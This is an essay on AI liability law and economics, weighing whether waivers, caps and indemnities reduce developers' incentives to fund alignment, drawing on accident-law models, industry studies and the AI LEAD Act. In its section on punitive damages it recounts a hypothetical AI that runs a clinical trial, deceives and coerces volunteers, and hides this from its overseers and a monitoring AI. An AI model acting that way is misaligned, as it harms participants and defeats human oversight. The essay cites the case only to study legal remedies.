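Ordinary software licences rely on copyright as well as contract. Copying a program without permission usually infringes copyright, so anyone who copies it needs the licence and must follow its conditions. Henderson and Lemley (2025) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that copyright probably doesn't protect model weights. American copyright requires a human author, and although people choose the data and the training method, an automated process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. The weights are also functional, and copyright doesn't protect a method of operation.

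Copyright protects compiled programs, which, like model weights, are long strings of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Henderson and Lemley argue that weights are different because they aren't a translation of anything, whereas a compiled program is a translation of code that a person wrote. If they are right, people who copy the weights don't need the developer's permission, and copying alone doesn't show that they accepted the developer's terms.

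The developer can still try to prove a contract in the usual way. In *Artifex v. Hancom* (2017), a federal judge in California let a software company sue for breach of an open-source licence, partly because the defendant had said publicly that it used the program under that licence. A business that advertised its product as "built with Llama" might struggle to deny that it accepted Meta's terms.

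But models are easily passed on. Henderson and Lemley report that researchers regularly re-upload models under different licences, even where they shouldn't. A deployer that downloads such a copy has agreed, at most, to the terms that came with it.

Henderson and Lemley mainly discuss restrictions on how people use models, but the same doubts apply to indemnities. An indemnity is a promise to pay, so without a contract Meta has nothing to enforce.

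Whether a disclaimer is binding matters less, because a deployer that never made a contract has no contractual promises to sue on. The economic loss rule would probably block a negligence claim for lost money either way. This becomes important if the person who downloaded the model is physically injured, since a valid waiver might defeat a negligence claim that would otherwise go ahead. Even a disclaimer that isn't binding could help the developer by showing that it had warned people about the risk.

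Google's 2024 terms for its open-weight Gemma models made users "solely responsible for Outputs and their subsequent uses", but a patient harmed by an output could still sue Google.

### Who answers after fine-tuning

Deployers often fine-tune a downloaded model, training it further on their own data to change how it behaves. Suppose the deployer in the hospital case had downloaded free weights, fine-tuned them on hospital records and run the agent on its own machines. The developer would have earned nothing from the deployer and couldn't have switched the agent off.

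Under negligence law, each company is liable for its own carelessness. The deployer chose the model, retrained it and gave it access to live records, so it would be the obvious defendant. The developer would be liable only if it had also been careless and that carelessness was a substantial factor in the harm. In California, AB 316 would stop either company from blaming the model's autonomy.

Open weights make it easier to find out where a fault came from. An expert could run the original model and the fine-tuned one on the same 20,000 hospital tasks. If both corrupted records equally often, the fine-tuning probably wasn't the cause, but if only the fine-tuned model did, the developer would have a strong defence. An outside expert can't easily make this comparison when the developer keeps the model on its own machines and may have changed it since.

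The hardest cases arise when fine-tuning removes a safeguard the developer built in. A manufacturer can often avoid liability if somebody altered its product in a way it couldn't have foreseen. But developers publish weights partly so that people can alter them, and Henderson and Lemley write that nobody can reliably prevent harmful modifications. Patients could argue that it was careless to publish a dangerous model whose safeguards anyone could remove. The developer would reply that the deployer chose to remove them, and that holding it liable for every altered copy would end open releases. No court is known to have decided a case like this.

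If a court blamed only the fine-tuning, the patients would have no claim against the developer, regardless of the licence terms. They would have to share the deployer's $100 million with the hospitals.

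## Whether the clauses weaken the incentive to invest in alignment

A clause that limits what a developer owes after an accident may make accidents more likely. A developer that expects to pay less has less reason to spend money on alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developer intends. The size of this effect depends on how much liability the clause removes and what else the developer stands to lose.

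### The deterrence argument

The argument against the clauses has four steps:

1. A developer pays for safety work only if the work saves it more than it costs.
2. Much of that saving is a lower chance of having to compensate people.
3. Exculpatory clauses reduce the compensation the developer would owe.
4. The developer therefore turns down some work that would have been worth doing.

The usual model comes from *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell 2002). Let x be what a company spends on care, p(x) the resulting chance of an accident, and h the harm an accident would do. The best level of care minimises x + p(x)h, but the company minimises x + p(x)L, where L is what the accident would cost the company. If L equals h, the company chooses the best level of care on its own.

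In one of Shavell's examples, an accident does 100 of harm and has a 15% chance of happening if the company takes no care. Spending 3 on care cuts the chance to 10%, and spending 6 cuts it to 8%. The total costs, counting both care and expected harm, are 15, 13 and 14. Moderate care is best, because raising spending from 3 to 6 prevents only 2 more of expected harm. If a cap halved what the company would owe, its own expected costs would be 7.5, 8 and 10, so it would take no care.

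Suppose an AI developer could spend $10 million a year on safety work that cuts the yearly chance of a $2 billion accident from 1% to 0.4%. Expected harm would fall by $12 million a year, from $20 million to $8 million, leaving society $2 million a year better off. But the developer will do the work only if an accident would cost it more than about $1.67 billion ($10 million divided by the 0.6% reduction in risk).

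| If the accident happens | Developer's liability | Yearly saving from the work | Worth $10 million to the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital case, every claim succeeds, no clauses | $2 billion | $12 million | Yes |
| The same, with the cap and indemnity | $1.863 billion | $11.2 million | Yes |
| Hospital case, hospitals can't recover, no clauses | $1.54 billion | $9.2 million | No |
| The same, with the cap and indemnity | $1.403 billion | $8.4 million | No |
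| Subscriber case, everyone recovers in full | $2 billion | $12 million | Yes |
| Subscriber case, courts enforce the $240 cap | $480 million | $2.9 million | No |

In the hospital case, the cap and the indemnity together remove at most $137 million of liability, which is too little to change the developer's decision to invest in alignment. But if the economic loss rule stops the hospitals from recovering their $460 million, the developer doesn't invest, even if its contracts contain no exculpatory clauses.

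The subscriber case supports the critics of waivers much better. An enforced cap removes three-quarters of the liability, so the safety work saves the developer less than a third of what it costs. Even without the cap, the work wouldn't pay for itself if a class-action waiver remained and only 1% of subscribers claimed, because it would save the developer just $120,000 a year.

These results depend on invented figures that put the work close to the break-even point. If the work cost $5 million, the developer would do it in every version of the hospital case, but would still not do it for subscribers under an enforced cap.

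A cap on each customer's claim also discourages some precautions far more than others. Dari Mattiacci (2003) treats a legal cap like a shortage of assets, since the injurer bears only part of the loss in both cases, and argues that the effect on incentives depends largely on how a precaution works. For example, a monitoring system might stop a misbehaving assistant halfway, so that each subscriber loses $500 instead of $1,000. It would prevent $1 billion of harm in an accident but save the developer nothing, because the developer would owe $240 per subscriber with or without it. A system that halved the number of victims would save the developer $240 million.

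A developer also decides whether to release a product at all. Suppose the whole 1% risk in the subscriber case comes from a new agent feature that would earn $5 million a year. Under the cap, the developer's expected liability is $4.8 million, so releasing the feature is just profitable even though the expected harm is $20 million.

### When liability depends on carelessness

The table assumes strict liability. A negligence rule can make the incentive stronger, because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing even if an accident follows. If a court would count the $10 million of safety work as part of reasonable care, the developer can spend that amount to avoid a 1% risk of the full liability. With the hospitals' losses excluded and both clauses in force, the expected liability is $14 million a year, so the developer does the work. For the capped subscribers it is only $4.8 million,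 so the developer still doesn't do the work.

This works only if the court knows what the developer should have done. Shavell thinks courts are especially likely to misjudge research decisions, because a judge has to work out, years later, whether a line of research looked promising enough at the time to justify its cost. A company may ignore a promising line of research if it expects no court to hear of it. Starting the research can even weaken the company's position in court, since the early results may prove that the opportunity existed.

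Alignment has this problem because nobody can say with confidence which research would have prevented a particular failure, so a developer that followed the usual practices might escape liability without doing the $10 million of extra work. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) is more hopeful about negligence. It argues that American courts judge companies by reasonable practice, not merely common practice, and that voluntary AI standards therefore already carry legal force. If a respected standard recommended the extra work, a developer would find it harder to defend skipping it. However, a standard can hardly require developers to make a research discovery, even though it can describe the tests and monitoring they should do.

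### The case for letting customers bargain

Defenders of waivers can reply that customers can make a company careful without suing, by choosing safer products. In another of Shavell's examples, a product costs 10 to make and does 9 of expected harm to its buyer. Care would add 2 to the production cost and reduce the expected harm to 3. A buyer who knows this compares a total cost of 19 with one of 15 and chooses the safer product despite its higher price. A careless company therefore loses its customers whether or not the law holds it liable.

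The same calculation applies to subscribers. Spread over 2 million people, the safety work costs $5 a year each. If subscribers receive no compensation, each faces a 1% chance of losing $1,000 without the safety work, an expected loss of $10 a year. The safety work reduces that to $4. Including the subscription and expected loss, the careless service costs $250 a year and the careful one $249. A well-informed subscriber would switch to save a dollar, so the developer would do the work to keep its customers.

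Bargaining can also leave risks with the person best able to control them. Shavell compares an electrical appliance whose dangers users can't affect with a commercial freezer, whose owner decides how much food to put in it and whether to maintain it. The freezer's maker might sensibly guarantee the motor but not the coolant system. Deployers, like the freezer's owner, can often limit the loss themselves. Suppose better backups would halve a deployer's $40 million loss. If the annual risk of that loss is 1%, the backups are worth $200,000 a year to a deployer that bears the loss itself, and nothing to one that expects the developer to pay for everything. A cap on the developer's liability preserves the deployer's reason to keep backups, though a court could have much the same effect by reducing the award to a careless deployer.

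If the developer and the deployer both understood the risk, the clauses between them might not affect safety. The cap and the indemnity move $137 million from the developer to the deployer. The deployer would then pay up to $0.8 million a year for work that reduced its own exposure. Added to the $11.2 million the developer saves, this comes to the full $12 million.

Patients and hospitals take no part in that negotiation. The two companies will take the patients' losses into account only because the patients can sue. If the hospitals can't sue the developer, but can take the deployer's last $100 million for breach of contract, the two companies together save only $9.8 million by doing the work, so they would skip it however well they understood the risk. The defence of waivers as informed bargains therefore applies to the clauses' effects on the parties, but gives no reason to leave third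 parties uncompensated.

### What customers can see

Shavell's conclusion reverses when customers can't tell one company's risks from another's. Companies then take care only if the law makes them liable, because customers won't reward them for the expense. If one service costs $240 with a 1% risk and another costs $245 with a 0.4% risk, a subscriber who can't see the risks buys the cheaper one.

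Customers could learn little about how careful a developer is from its accident record. A careless developer with a 1% yearly risk has a 95% chance of going five years without an accident, and a careful one with a 0.4% risk has a 98% chance, so their records would probably look the same. A developer's own assurances wouldn't settle the matter either. *Catastrophic Liability* warns that secrecy in AI development makes it "difficult or impossible" for policymakers and researchers to assess such claims.

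Shavell expects commercial customers to know more about risks than consumers do, because they buy repeatedly and in quantity. A deployer may know from months of use how often an agent makes small mistakes, but it learns little about rare failures this way, and an update to the model can make its experience outdated.

We can't tell from standard terms whether customers have made an informed choice. Buyers who understood a risk and could easily control it might prefer a lower price to a warranty, but buyers who had never thought of the risk would also refuse to pay for one. Shavell imagines an electric pencil sharpener that throws off splinters. If nobody knows about the splinters, a manufacturer that covers the injuries has higher costs than one that disclaims liability, but attracts no more customers. Nearly all AI developers limit their liability, which fits either explanation. The $1,000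 losses in the subscriber case look more like a risk that buyers haven't thought of, because most people have never seen an assistant empty an account.

### Reputation

A developer may still take care because a disaster would drive its customers away. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) give several examples in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*. Tylenol's share of the painkiller market fell from 35% to 5% in 1982 after seven people died from contaminated capsules. Odwalla's juice sales fell by 90% after an outbreak of E. coli. Buyers also reward safety, as when Volvo charged more for cars that did well in crash tests. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that product liability may not be worth its cost for many widely sold goods, which already attract reporters and regulators.

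For the capped subscribers, the developer would have to face another $1.19 billion of losses, almost two and a half years of their subscription payments, before the safety work pays for itself. A developer with only these customers couldn't lose that much quickly, but one with a large business elsewhere might. The gap is much smaller in the hospital case. If the hospitals can't recover and both clauses hold, a reputational loss of about $264 million would be enough to make the developer do the work, compared with $127 million without the clauses.

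Some alignment work also pays for itself through sales. An agent that follows instructions is more useful than one that doesn't, so developers have a strong reason to fix mistakes that customers notice each week. They have less incentive to work on failures that almost never happen, because that work barely improves the product in everyday use.

Polinsky and Shavell accept that reputation works badly when harms are rare, slow to appear, concealed or hard to trace to a product, or when the people a company hurts aren't its customers. A pizza shop loses business if its pizzas poison people, but probably not if its delivery vans hit pedestrians. Exxon's quarterly revenue rose from $22.2 billion to $23.6 billion after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in 1989. For this reason, Polinsky and Shavell think the case for liability is stronger when the victims are strangers, whose claims waivers leave intact.

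AI may be a less extreme case than the pizza vans. If an agent corrupted one hospital's records, other hospitals might reasonably fear for their own, since they rely on the same model. But a customer using the model to write advertisements could decide that the failure didn't affect them.

*The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2010) is a sharp reply to Polinsky and Shavell. Goldberg and Zipursky complain that Polinsky and Shavell's article demands strong evidence for the benefits of liability but accepts a few anecdotes about markets. One of those anecdotes, the Tylenol case, was about criminal tampering. Markets also react late, after a dangerous product has hurt people. Goldberg and Zipursky also ask why liability should be the one to go if liability and regulation do duplicate each other.

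Their most useful point for assessing waivers is that lawsuits often produce the information that customers and regulators act on. A plaintiff can force a company to hand over its internal tests, and the press can report them. Arbitration clauses and class-action waivers reduce the number of public cases, so they may weaken the pressure from reputation as well as from damages. Anyone who relies on well-informed customers to defend waivers has to explain how those customers will get their information with fewer public cases.

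Polinsky and Shavell's strongest argument is about legal costs. They report that for each dollar injured customers receive through product liability, the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal expenses. In the subscriber case, the expected harm is $20 million a year with neither liability nor the safety work. Full liability would make the developer spend $10 million on that work and cut the harm to $8 million, but at that rate it would also add $8 million in expected legal costs. The total would be $26 million, so liability would make matters worse.

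The result changes if legal costs are below 25 cents for each dollar of compensation. One class action over 2 million nearly identical losses should cost far less per dollar of compensation than the average injury case, which needs its own medical evidence. Cheaper or more effective safety work would also strengthen the case for liability. Still, the calculation shows why a rule that makes developers more careful may not be worth its cost. Goldberg and Zipursky would object that the calculation is incomplete, because they think a person wrongfully injured by a dangerous product should be able to hold its maker accountable.

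### Developers that can't pay

Even a developer with no waivers can't lose more than it owns. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that an injurer with $30,000 treats a possible $100,000 judgment the same as a $30,000 one. Similarly, a power company worth $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because its losses stop at $100 million.

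In the $2 billion accidents, a developer worth $1 billion would save at most $6 million a year by doing the $10 million of safety work, even if every victim could sue and win. Removing the deployer's cap and indemnity would not change the saving, because the patients' claims alone could bankrupt the developer. The subscribers' cap would still reduce the saving from $6 million to $2.9 million, but both amounts are less than the cost of the work.

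The clauses matter less as the damage from an accident grows beyond what the developer could pay. They matter most for accidents large enough to hurt the developer but small enough for it to survive.

The obvious remedy is to make developers buy liability insurance. Companies with few assets seldom buy enough voluntarily, because much of the premium would cover losses they could never have paid. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 who bought $100,000 of cover would spend 70% of the premium on losses that would otherwise fall on his victims.

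Compulsory insurance makes companies more careful if insurers can see how careful each one is. An insurer covering the full $2 billion would charge about $20 million a year for the 1% risk, ignoring its own costs, and $8 million for the 0.4% risk. The developer would do the safety work to save $12 million in premiums. If the insurer couldn't observe the work, the premium would be the same either way, and a fully insured developer would have no financial reason to do the work. It could end up less careful than an uninsured developer that feared bankruptcy. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, reaches the same mixed conclusion.

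Insurers can check whether a factory has sprinklers, but it is much harder to check whether alignment training has removed a rare failure, as METR's doubts about Anthropic's own methods suggest. Other remedies also have drawbacks. A minimum-assets rule excludes small companies that could have paid for the expected harm, and safety regulation is limited by what the regulator knows.

### Punitive damages for near misses

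In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. A 0.2% chance of doing $1 trillion of harm has an expected cost of $2 billion. A developer worth $50 billion would treat that expected cost as only $100 million, because it can't lose more than it is worth. After a bad enough catastrophe, there might also be no working court to sue in.

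*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes making developers pay before a catastrophe happens. If a model does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe, the court should add punitive damages for the catastrophe that didn't happen. Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial, struggles to recruit volunteers and resorts to deception and coercion. It hides this from the people in charge and from another AI system that monitors it. The drug then injures 100 participants, each of whom suffers $100,000 of harm.

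Ordinary damages would total $10 million. If a jury found that releasing the system had created a 0.2% risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe, Weil would add the whole expected loss of $2 billion, or $20 million for each participant. The developer would then have a reason to take the larger risk seriously while it could still pay.

Courts would have to change the law to do this, because they require malice or recklessness and are reluctant to award many times the actual loss. In Weil's example, the award is 200 times the loss, and Weil wants such awards allowed even for ordinary negligence or under strict liability. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) reports that, in a talk there in February, Weil also proposed strict liability and compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities.

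Waivers could defeat the proposal when the near miss hurts customers. A customer bound by a $240 cap couldn't collect $20 million in punitive damages, though the clinical-trial participants could, because they aren't party to the contract. A legislature that wanted developers to face punitive damages for near misses regardless of who was hurt would have to ban contract terms that waive those damages.

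### Weil's critics

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), see liability mainly as a way to fill gaps until governments regulate AI properly. They doubt that tort law can deal with very large harms. They also worry that strict liability would hold back innovation, that courts would adapt too slowly and that some developers would press on regardless.

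Weil replies that legislatures could act without waiting for the courts, and that insurers could restrain a reckless developer by refusing to cover it. Strict liability would discourage only products whose risks exceed their benefits, and governments could subsidise research that benefits everyone. Weil also argues that regulators are good at enforcing known safety measures but bad at making companies look for new ones. Since nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe, Weil wants developers to profit from finding out. An ordinary negligence rule wouldn't give them that incentive if it required only established precautions.

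The hardest number to estimate is the chance of the catastrophe that didn't happen. If one expert told the jury 0.2% and another 0.002%, the punitive award could be $2 billion or $20 million. Weil answers that regulators have to make the same estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury would make it later, after seeing how the system failed. The comparison with regulators is fair, but the estimate is still too unreliable for a company to plan around.

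The scheme also depends on near misses happening and reaching court. If only one dangerous deployment in ten led to such a lawsuit, a developer facing the $2 billion award would pay an average of $200 million per dangerous deployment. Courts could multiply the award by ten to make up for this, but that might bankrupt the company, which is the problem Weil set out to solve. Weil accepts that the scheme works badly if near misses are unlikely.

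A developer might also learn to prevent embarrassing small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. In the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of the longer article, Weil agrees that this is a danger and proposes making punitive damages depend heavily on how closely the small harm is correlated with the catastrophic risk. Under such a formula, a developer would gain little by filtering one suspicious phrase out of recruitment emails and more by training the system not to deceive people. A jury would need to know a great deal about alignment to distinguish between the two kinds of fix.

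Ramakrishnan has since gone further, calling tort liability "actively perverse" in some respects, because society relies on developers to discover what their models might do, and a developer that gets a worrying test result creates evidence against itself. Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to investigate instead.

Liability caps can give developers a further reason not to test for serious faults. In California, a cap usually holds if a developer was merely careless, but not against a tort claim if it knew of a serious fault and released the model anyway. In the subscriber case, that knowledge could raise the developer's liability from $480 million to $2 billion. A developer that expects a fault to be too expensive to fix could therefore avoid $1.52 billion in additional liability by not testing for it, unless a court would treat the failure to test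 as gross negligence in itself. A developer that intends to fix whatever it finds has little reason to avoid testing.

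## Evidence from other industries on liability and care

No empirical study seems to have tested whether liability clauses change what AI developers spend on safety. The research on AI liability published in 2026 is mostly theoretical. The nearest evidence comes from other industries, where economists have studied what companies did after a court or a legislature changed how much they could lose.

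### Models of AI liability

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a developer and the firms that build on its AI. All of them can pay for extra safety training, and accidents add to their costs. The paper assumes that safety training never makes the AI less useful, so it leaves out one reason a real company might skimp on that training.

One company's safety spending can also replace another's. Researchers writing in Fast Company Middle East describe a model in which a weak safety rule that applies only to deployers makes the final product less safe than no rule at all. The deployer obeys, but the developer cuts its safety spending by more than the deployer adds. An indemnity could conceivably have a similar effect, since it also puts the pressure on deployers. The researchers say their model doesn't measure the effect of any existing law.

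De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) ask in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* who should pay when a model states something false. They find that making deployers liable can be worthwhile only if it leads them to monitor the system. Gans (2026) studies deliberate attacks in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* and finds that partial liability can be better than full liability if delaying public access to a model is costly.

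Models like these can show that an effect is possible, but not how large it is.

### A ruling that protected parent companies

The closest real test of the deterrence argument concerns toxic waste. Under a 1980 law known as Superfund, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can make companies pay to clean up sites they have polluted. The average clean-up costs $43 million, which can bankrupt the subsidiary that ran the site. Whether the EPA could pursue the parent company used to depend on where the plant was. Some federal appeals courts held a parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary, or could have done so. Others held it liable only if it had abused the corporate form, for instance to commit fraud. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the broader tests, which reduced the potential liability of parents with plants in regions where courts had used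 them.

Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in those regions with plants elsewhere, using data on 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003. After the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection released 5–9% more toxic waste into the ground, relative to the comparison plants. They also cut back on pollution-reducing changes to equipment and processes, by 15–17% on the main estimates and by up to 35% on others. Their output didn't measurably change, so higher production doesn't explain the extra pollution.

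The increase is unlikely to be a coincidence, because plants in the same regions without a parent company showed none. It came mainly from subsidiaries with poor credit, whose parents would have been most likely to have to pay. Investors noticed too, and around the time the Supreme Court heard the case, shares in parents with many affected plants rose about 1% more than shares in other parents.

However, the rise in pollution is less certain than it looks. Nearly 85% of the observations are zeros, because most plants put none of a given chemical into the ground. Akey and Appel added one pound to every figure and took logarithms. On that scale, a plant that goes from 0 to 100 pounds counts as much as one that goes from 100 to 10,200. Poisson regression, which can handle zeros without this adjustment, gives a 5% fall in the simplest version of the analysis. The margin of error runs from a fall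 of about 27% to a rise of about 25%, so with this method the data don't show whether pollution rose or fell. But Poisson regression can be far from the best method for data with many zeros and uneven variation, as Capponi and Qu (2025) show in *Handling Sparse Non-negative Data in Finance*.

The finding about precautions is more reliable, because a plant either reported taking a step or it didn't, which leaves no scale to dispute. It also matters more for AI, because it supports the last step of the deterrence argument, that a company which expects to pay less will turn down some safety work. Plants did less re-engineering, but habits such as better record-keeping didn't change. A developer that expects to pay less might similarly keep up its routine tests but fund less new alignment research.

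Liability doesn't guarantee that a company will be careful. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) examine how the chemical company DuPont came to emit the toxic chemical PFOA for six decades. They argue that lawsuits, regulation and reputation all failed to deter it, and that a company can profit from doing harm when all three fail together. The study covers one company, chosen because things went badly wrong, so it can't show how often deterrence fails. But DuPont's neighbours were harmed even though they hadn't signed a waiver of liability.

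### Oil drillers that had to buy insurance

Small oil drillers could once pollute the groundwater, go bankrupt and leave other people with the cost. In 2001, Texas began requiring drillers to buy private insurance for damage that their own assets could not cover.

*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used state records to measure the law's effect and found that small drillers' environmental record improved substantially and that they produced less. The American Economic Association's summary of the study, *Risky business* (2019), shows that small drillers broke water-protection rules noticeably less often after the law took effect, while large drillers showed no meaningful change. The theory of judgment-proof companies predicts this difference, because large drillers could already have paid for the damage they caused.

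Some of the improvement came from the drillers with the worst records leaving the market, rather than from drillers becoming more careful. Larger companies with better records took over most of the lost production. Compulsory insurance for AI developers might also work partly by driving out the weaker ones, leaving customers with fewer to choose from.

The Texas insurers could set premiums using each driller's safety history, which was informative because drillers broke the rules often. An AI insurer would lack this advantage because AI catastrophes are rare.

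A leading AI developer could probably pay for a $2 billion accident, as a large driller could, so an insurance rule might not change its behaviour much. It couldn't pay for a $1 trillion accident, just as a small driller couldn't pay for a much smaller one, but it would struggle to find an insurer able to cover the loss.

### Liability and new products

Opponents of stricter liability worry that it would discourage innovation. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) found that low or moderate liability costs increased product innovation among manufacturing firms, while very high costs reduced it. At the average level of liability costs, liability raised research spending relative to a firm's size by 15%. The effect was stronger for research on products than for research on manufacturing processes, which makes sense if companies were redesigning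 products to avoid lawsuits. But research budgets cover much more than safety, so the 15% figure doesn't show how much safer the products became.

Ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers, which might suggest that they have room for more liability before it discourages them. I wouldn't put much weight on this inference, because a developer's liability may be close to nothing in most years and enormous in one, and a study of average costs is a poor guide to how companies react to that.

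Medical implants are a closer comparison. Around 1990, patients sued DuPont over failed jaw implants that contained its Teflon. The small company that made the implants had gone bankrupt, and DuPont had earned only a few cents from each one. DuPont and several other suppliers of polymers, the materials plastics are made from, stopped selling them for permanent implants. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) compared implants with technologies that the lawsuits hadn't affected. It found that the suppliers' liability risk greatly reduced innovation in implants but had no significant effect on patents for polymers.

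In the hospital case too, the deployer can't pay and its supplier is much richer. If the whole 1% yearly risk came from this one deployer, patients' claims alone would cost the developer an expected $15 million a year, against $3 million in fees. The $10 million of safety work would reduce the expected claims to $6 million, which is still twice the fees, so the developer would do better to stop selling to hospital software companies. Society would lose from that only if the software was worth more to hospitals than the harm it risked. The deployer's liability cap would hardly affect the decision, since it saves the developer only an expected $370,000 a year.

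DuPont stopped selling Teflon for implants soon after patients began to sue, yet it kept emitting PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon. One likely reason is that the patients knew what had hurt them, while people who drank polluted water did not. AI accidents could be either kind. Everyone would notice if an agent shut down a hospital's computers, but a patient who got the wrong dose because an agent had altered a record might never find out why.

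Galasso and Luo (2026), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, looked at lawsuits over medical devices more generally. Litigation led to fewer new products, but the decline didn't spread to other categories of device, and companies didn't patent less. Litigation also appeared to make companies develop safer devices. Viscusi, however, argues in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* that the law often has adverse consequences, partly because people are bad at weighing risk against cost. The disagreement matters because a waiver is easier to defend if the lawsuits it prevents would have done little for safety.

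### Who reads the terms

Defenders of standard contracts often argue that not every customer needs to read them. If a few careful shoppers avoid a seller with bad terms, the seller has a reason to improve the terms for everyone.

Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tested whether there are enough such shoppers by tracking the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. At that rate, between 2,000 and 4,000 of the 2 million subscribers would open the developer's terms, and fewer still would reach the $240 cap.

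Displaying the terms more prominently probably wouldn't help. In *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, Marotta-Wurgler also used browsing data and found that prominence had little effect on how many shoppers read a licence. Those who read it were just as likely to buy the software if the terms were one-sided, perhaps because they didn't understand the terms or expected nothing better elsewhere.

These findings make it hard to believe that subscribers knowingly accept a liability cap in return for a lower price. They are weaker evidence about whether subscribers choose safer products, because someone can avoid a service with a bad reputation without reading its terms. But a subscriber who wrongly assumes that the developer would cover a $1,000 loss has less reason to pay extra for a careful developer.

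Both studies are about people shopping for software online. A deployer that spends $3 million a year has lawyers who can read the contract, so the argument for letting customers bargain is still plausible for large businesses.

### Clauses that courts would not enforce

A void clause can still save a company money if customers believe it is binding. The best evidence comes from residential leases. In *On the Surprising Use of Unenforceable Contract Terms*, the legal scholar Meirav Furth-Matzkin compared 70 Boston-area leases with Massachusetts law. Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, reports that 51 of the leases, or 73%, contained at least one unenforceable clause. Furth-Matzkin also surveyed 279 tenants, whose answers suggested that tenants in a dispute are likely to treat their lease terms as binding.

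Furth-Matzkin (2019), in *The Harmful Effects of Unenforceable Contract Terms*, ran experiments to test whether unenforceable lease terms cause tenants to give up their rights. Tenants were more willing to bear costs that the law puts on the landlord if their lease contained an unenforceable term shifting those costs to them. A survey can't establish this causal effect, because tenants might have given up their rights anyway.

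Landlords may use these clauses because they copy standard forms, rather than to exploit people who don't know the law. In *Leases as Forms*, Hoffman and Strezhnev (2021) analysed about 170,000 leases that landlords had filed in Philadelphia eviction cases between 2005 and 2019. Unenforceable terms were common, but they were associated with more expensive homes in richer, whiter parts of the city. Hoffman and Strezhnev link this to standard forms that landlords share or buy online for a small fee. AI developers also seem to have borrowed most of their terms from other online businesses. A void clause can deter people from making claims even if the company didn't intend it to.

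Suppose 1% of the subscribers would each claim $1,000 if they knew that a court wouldn't enforce the cap. The developer would owe them $20 million. If half of them saw the $240 limit and gave up, the clause would save the developer $10 million even though no court had upheld it. The real effect could be smaller than it is for tenants, who may not want to upset a landlord they depend on, because a subscriber who has lost $1,000 can cancel and complain. The effect would also be much smaller in a class action, since a lawyer who knew that the cap was void would decide whether to sue.

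### Why rare disasters are hard to study

None of these studies tests a waiver of liability for a rare disaster, and probably none could. Factories release waste every year, so economists can compare their releases before and after a change in the law, but catastrophes are too rare for that kind of comparison. To have an 80% chance of telling a 1% yearly risk from a 0.4% risk, a study would need about 3,000 combined years of operation by developers with a waiver and another 3,000 by developers without one. With ten developers in each group, that would take 300 years.

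The results from everyday accidents may not carry over to catastrophic AI failures. Managers might ignore a 1% risk, in which case a waiver would change nothing. But if customers overlook the risk too, removing liability could do more damage than the pollution studies suggest.

Researchers could study companies' safety spending rather than their accidents if they had the data. The EPA makes factories report both their emissions and the steps they take to reduce them. SB 53 makes the largest AI developers publish their safety frameworks but not their alignment budgets.

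A comparison group would also be hard to find. Akey and Appel could compare plants in different regions because each plant faced the rules of its own region, but a developer usually trains one model for customers everywhere. If the EU's ban on waivers led a developer to do more alignment work, its American customers would get the safer model too, and comparing the EU with the US would miss the ban's effect.

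## What a statutory ban would change

A legislature could forbid exculpatory clauses in AI contracts, as Article 15 of the EU's Product Liability Directive does for claims by injured people. No American statute seems to do this specifically for AI, but a bill in the US Senate would. The effect of a ban would depend heavily on its wording, because a ban on liability caps doesn't necessarily cover indemnities or arbitration clauses.

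### Section 201 of the AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, a bipartisan bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025, would make AI developers liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous defects. Developers would be strictly liable for such defects, even to people who have no contract with them.

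Section 201 applies to developers' contracts with deployers, and to the "terms and conditions" of both. It forbids any term that:

- "waives any right";
- "proscribes any forum or procedure"; or
- "unreasonably limits liability" for harm the AI system causes.

A term giving up all negligence claims plainly waives a right, but a cap is harder to classify. A subscriber could argue that a $240 cap waives the right to the other $760 of a $1,000 loss. But then the bill's phrase about limiting liability would add almost nothing, and courts try to give every phrase some effect. A judge would probably treat a cap as a limit, and the bill allows reasonable limits.

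Unlike the UK's 1977 Act, the bill doesn't tell judges what to consider when they decide whether a limit is reasonable. One judge might think a rich developer should pay for the whole $1,000 loss it caused, while another might think a refund of a year's fees is generous. Judges would be more likely to uphold a $3 million cap that a deployer's lawyers had negotiated.

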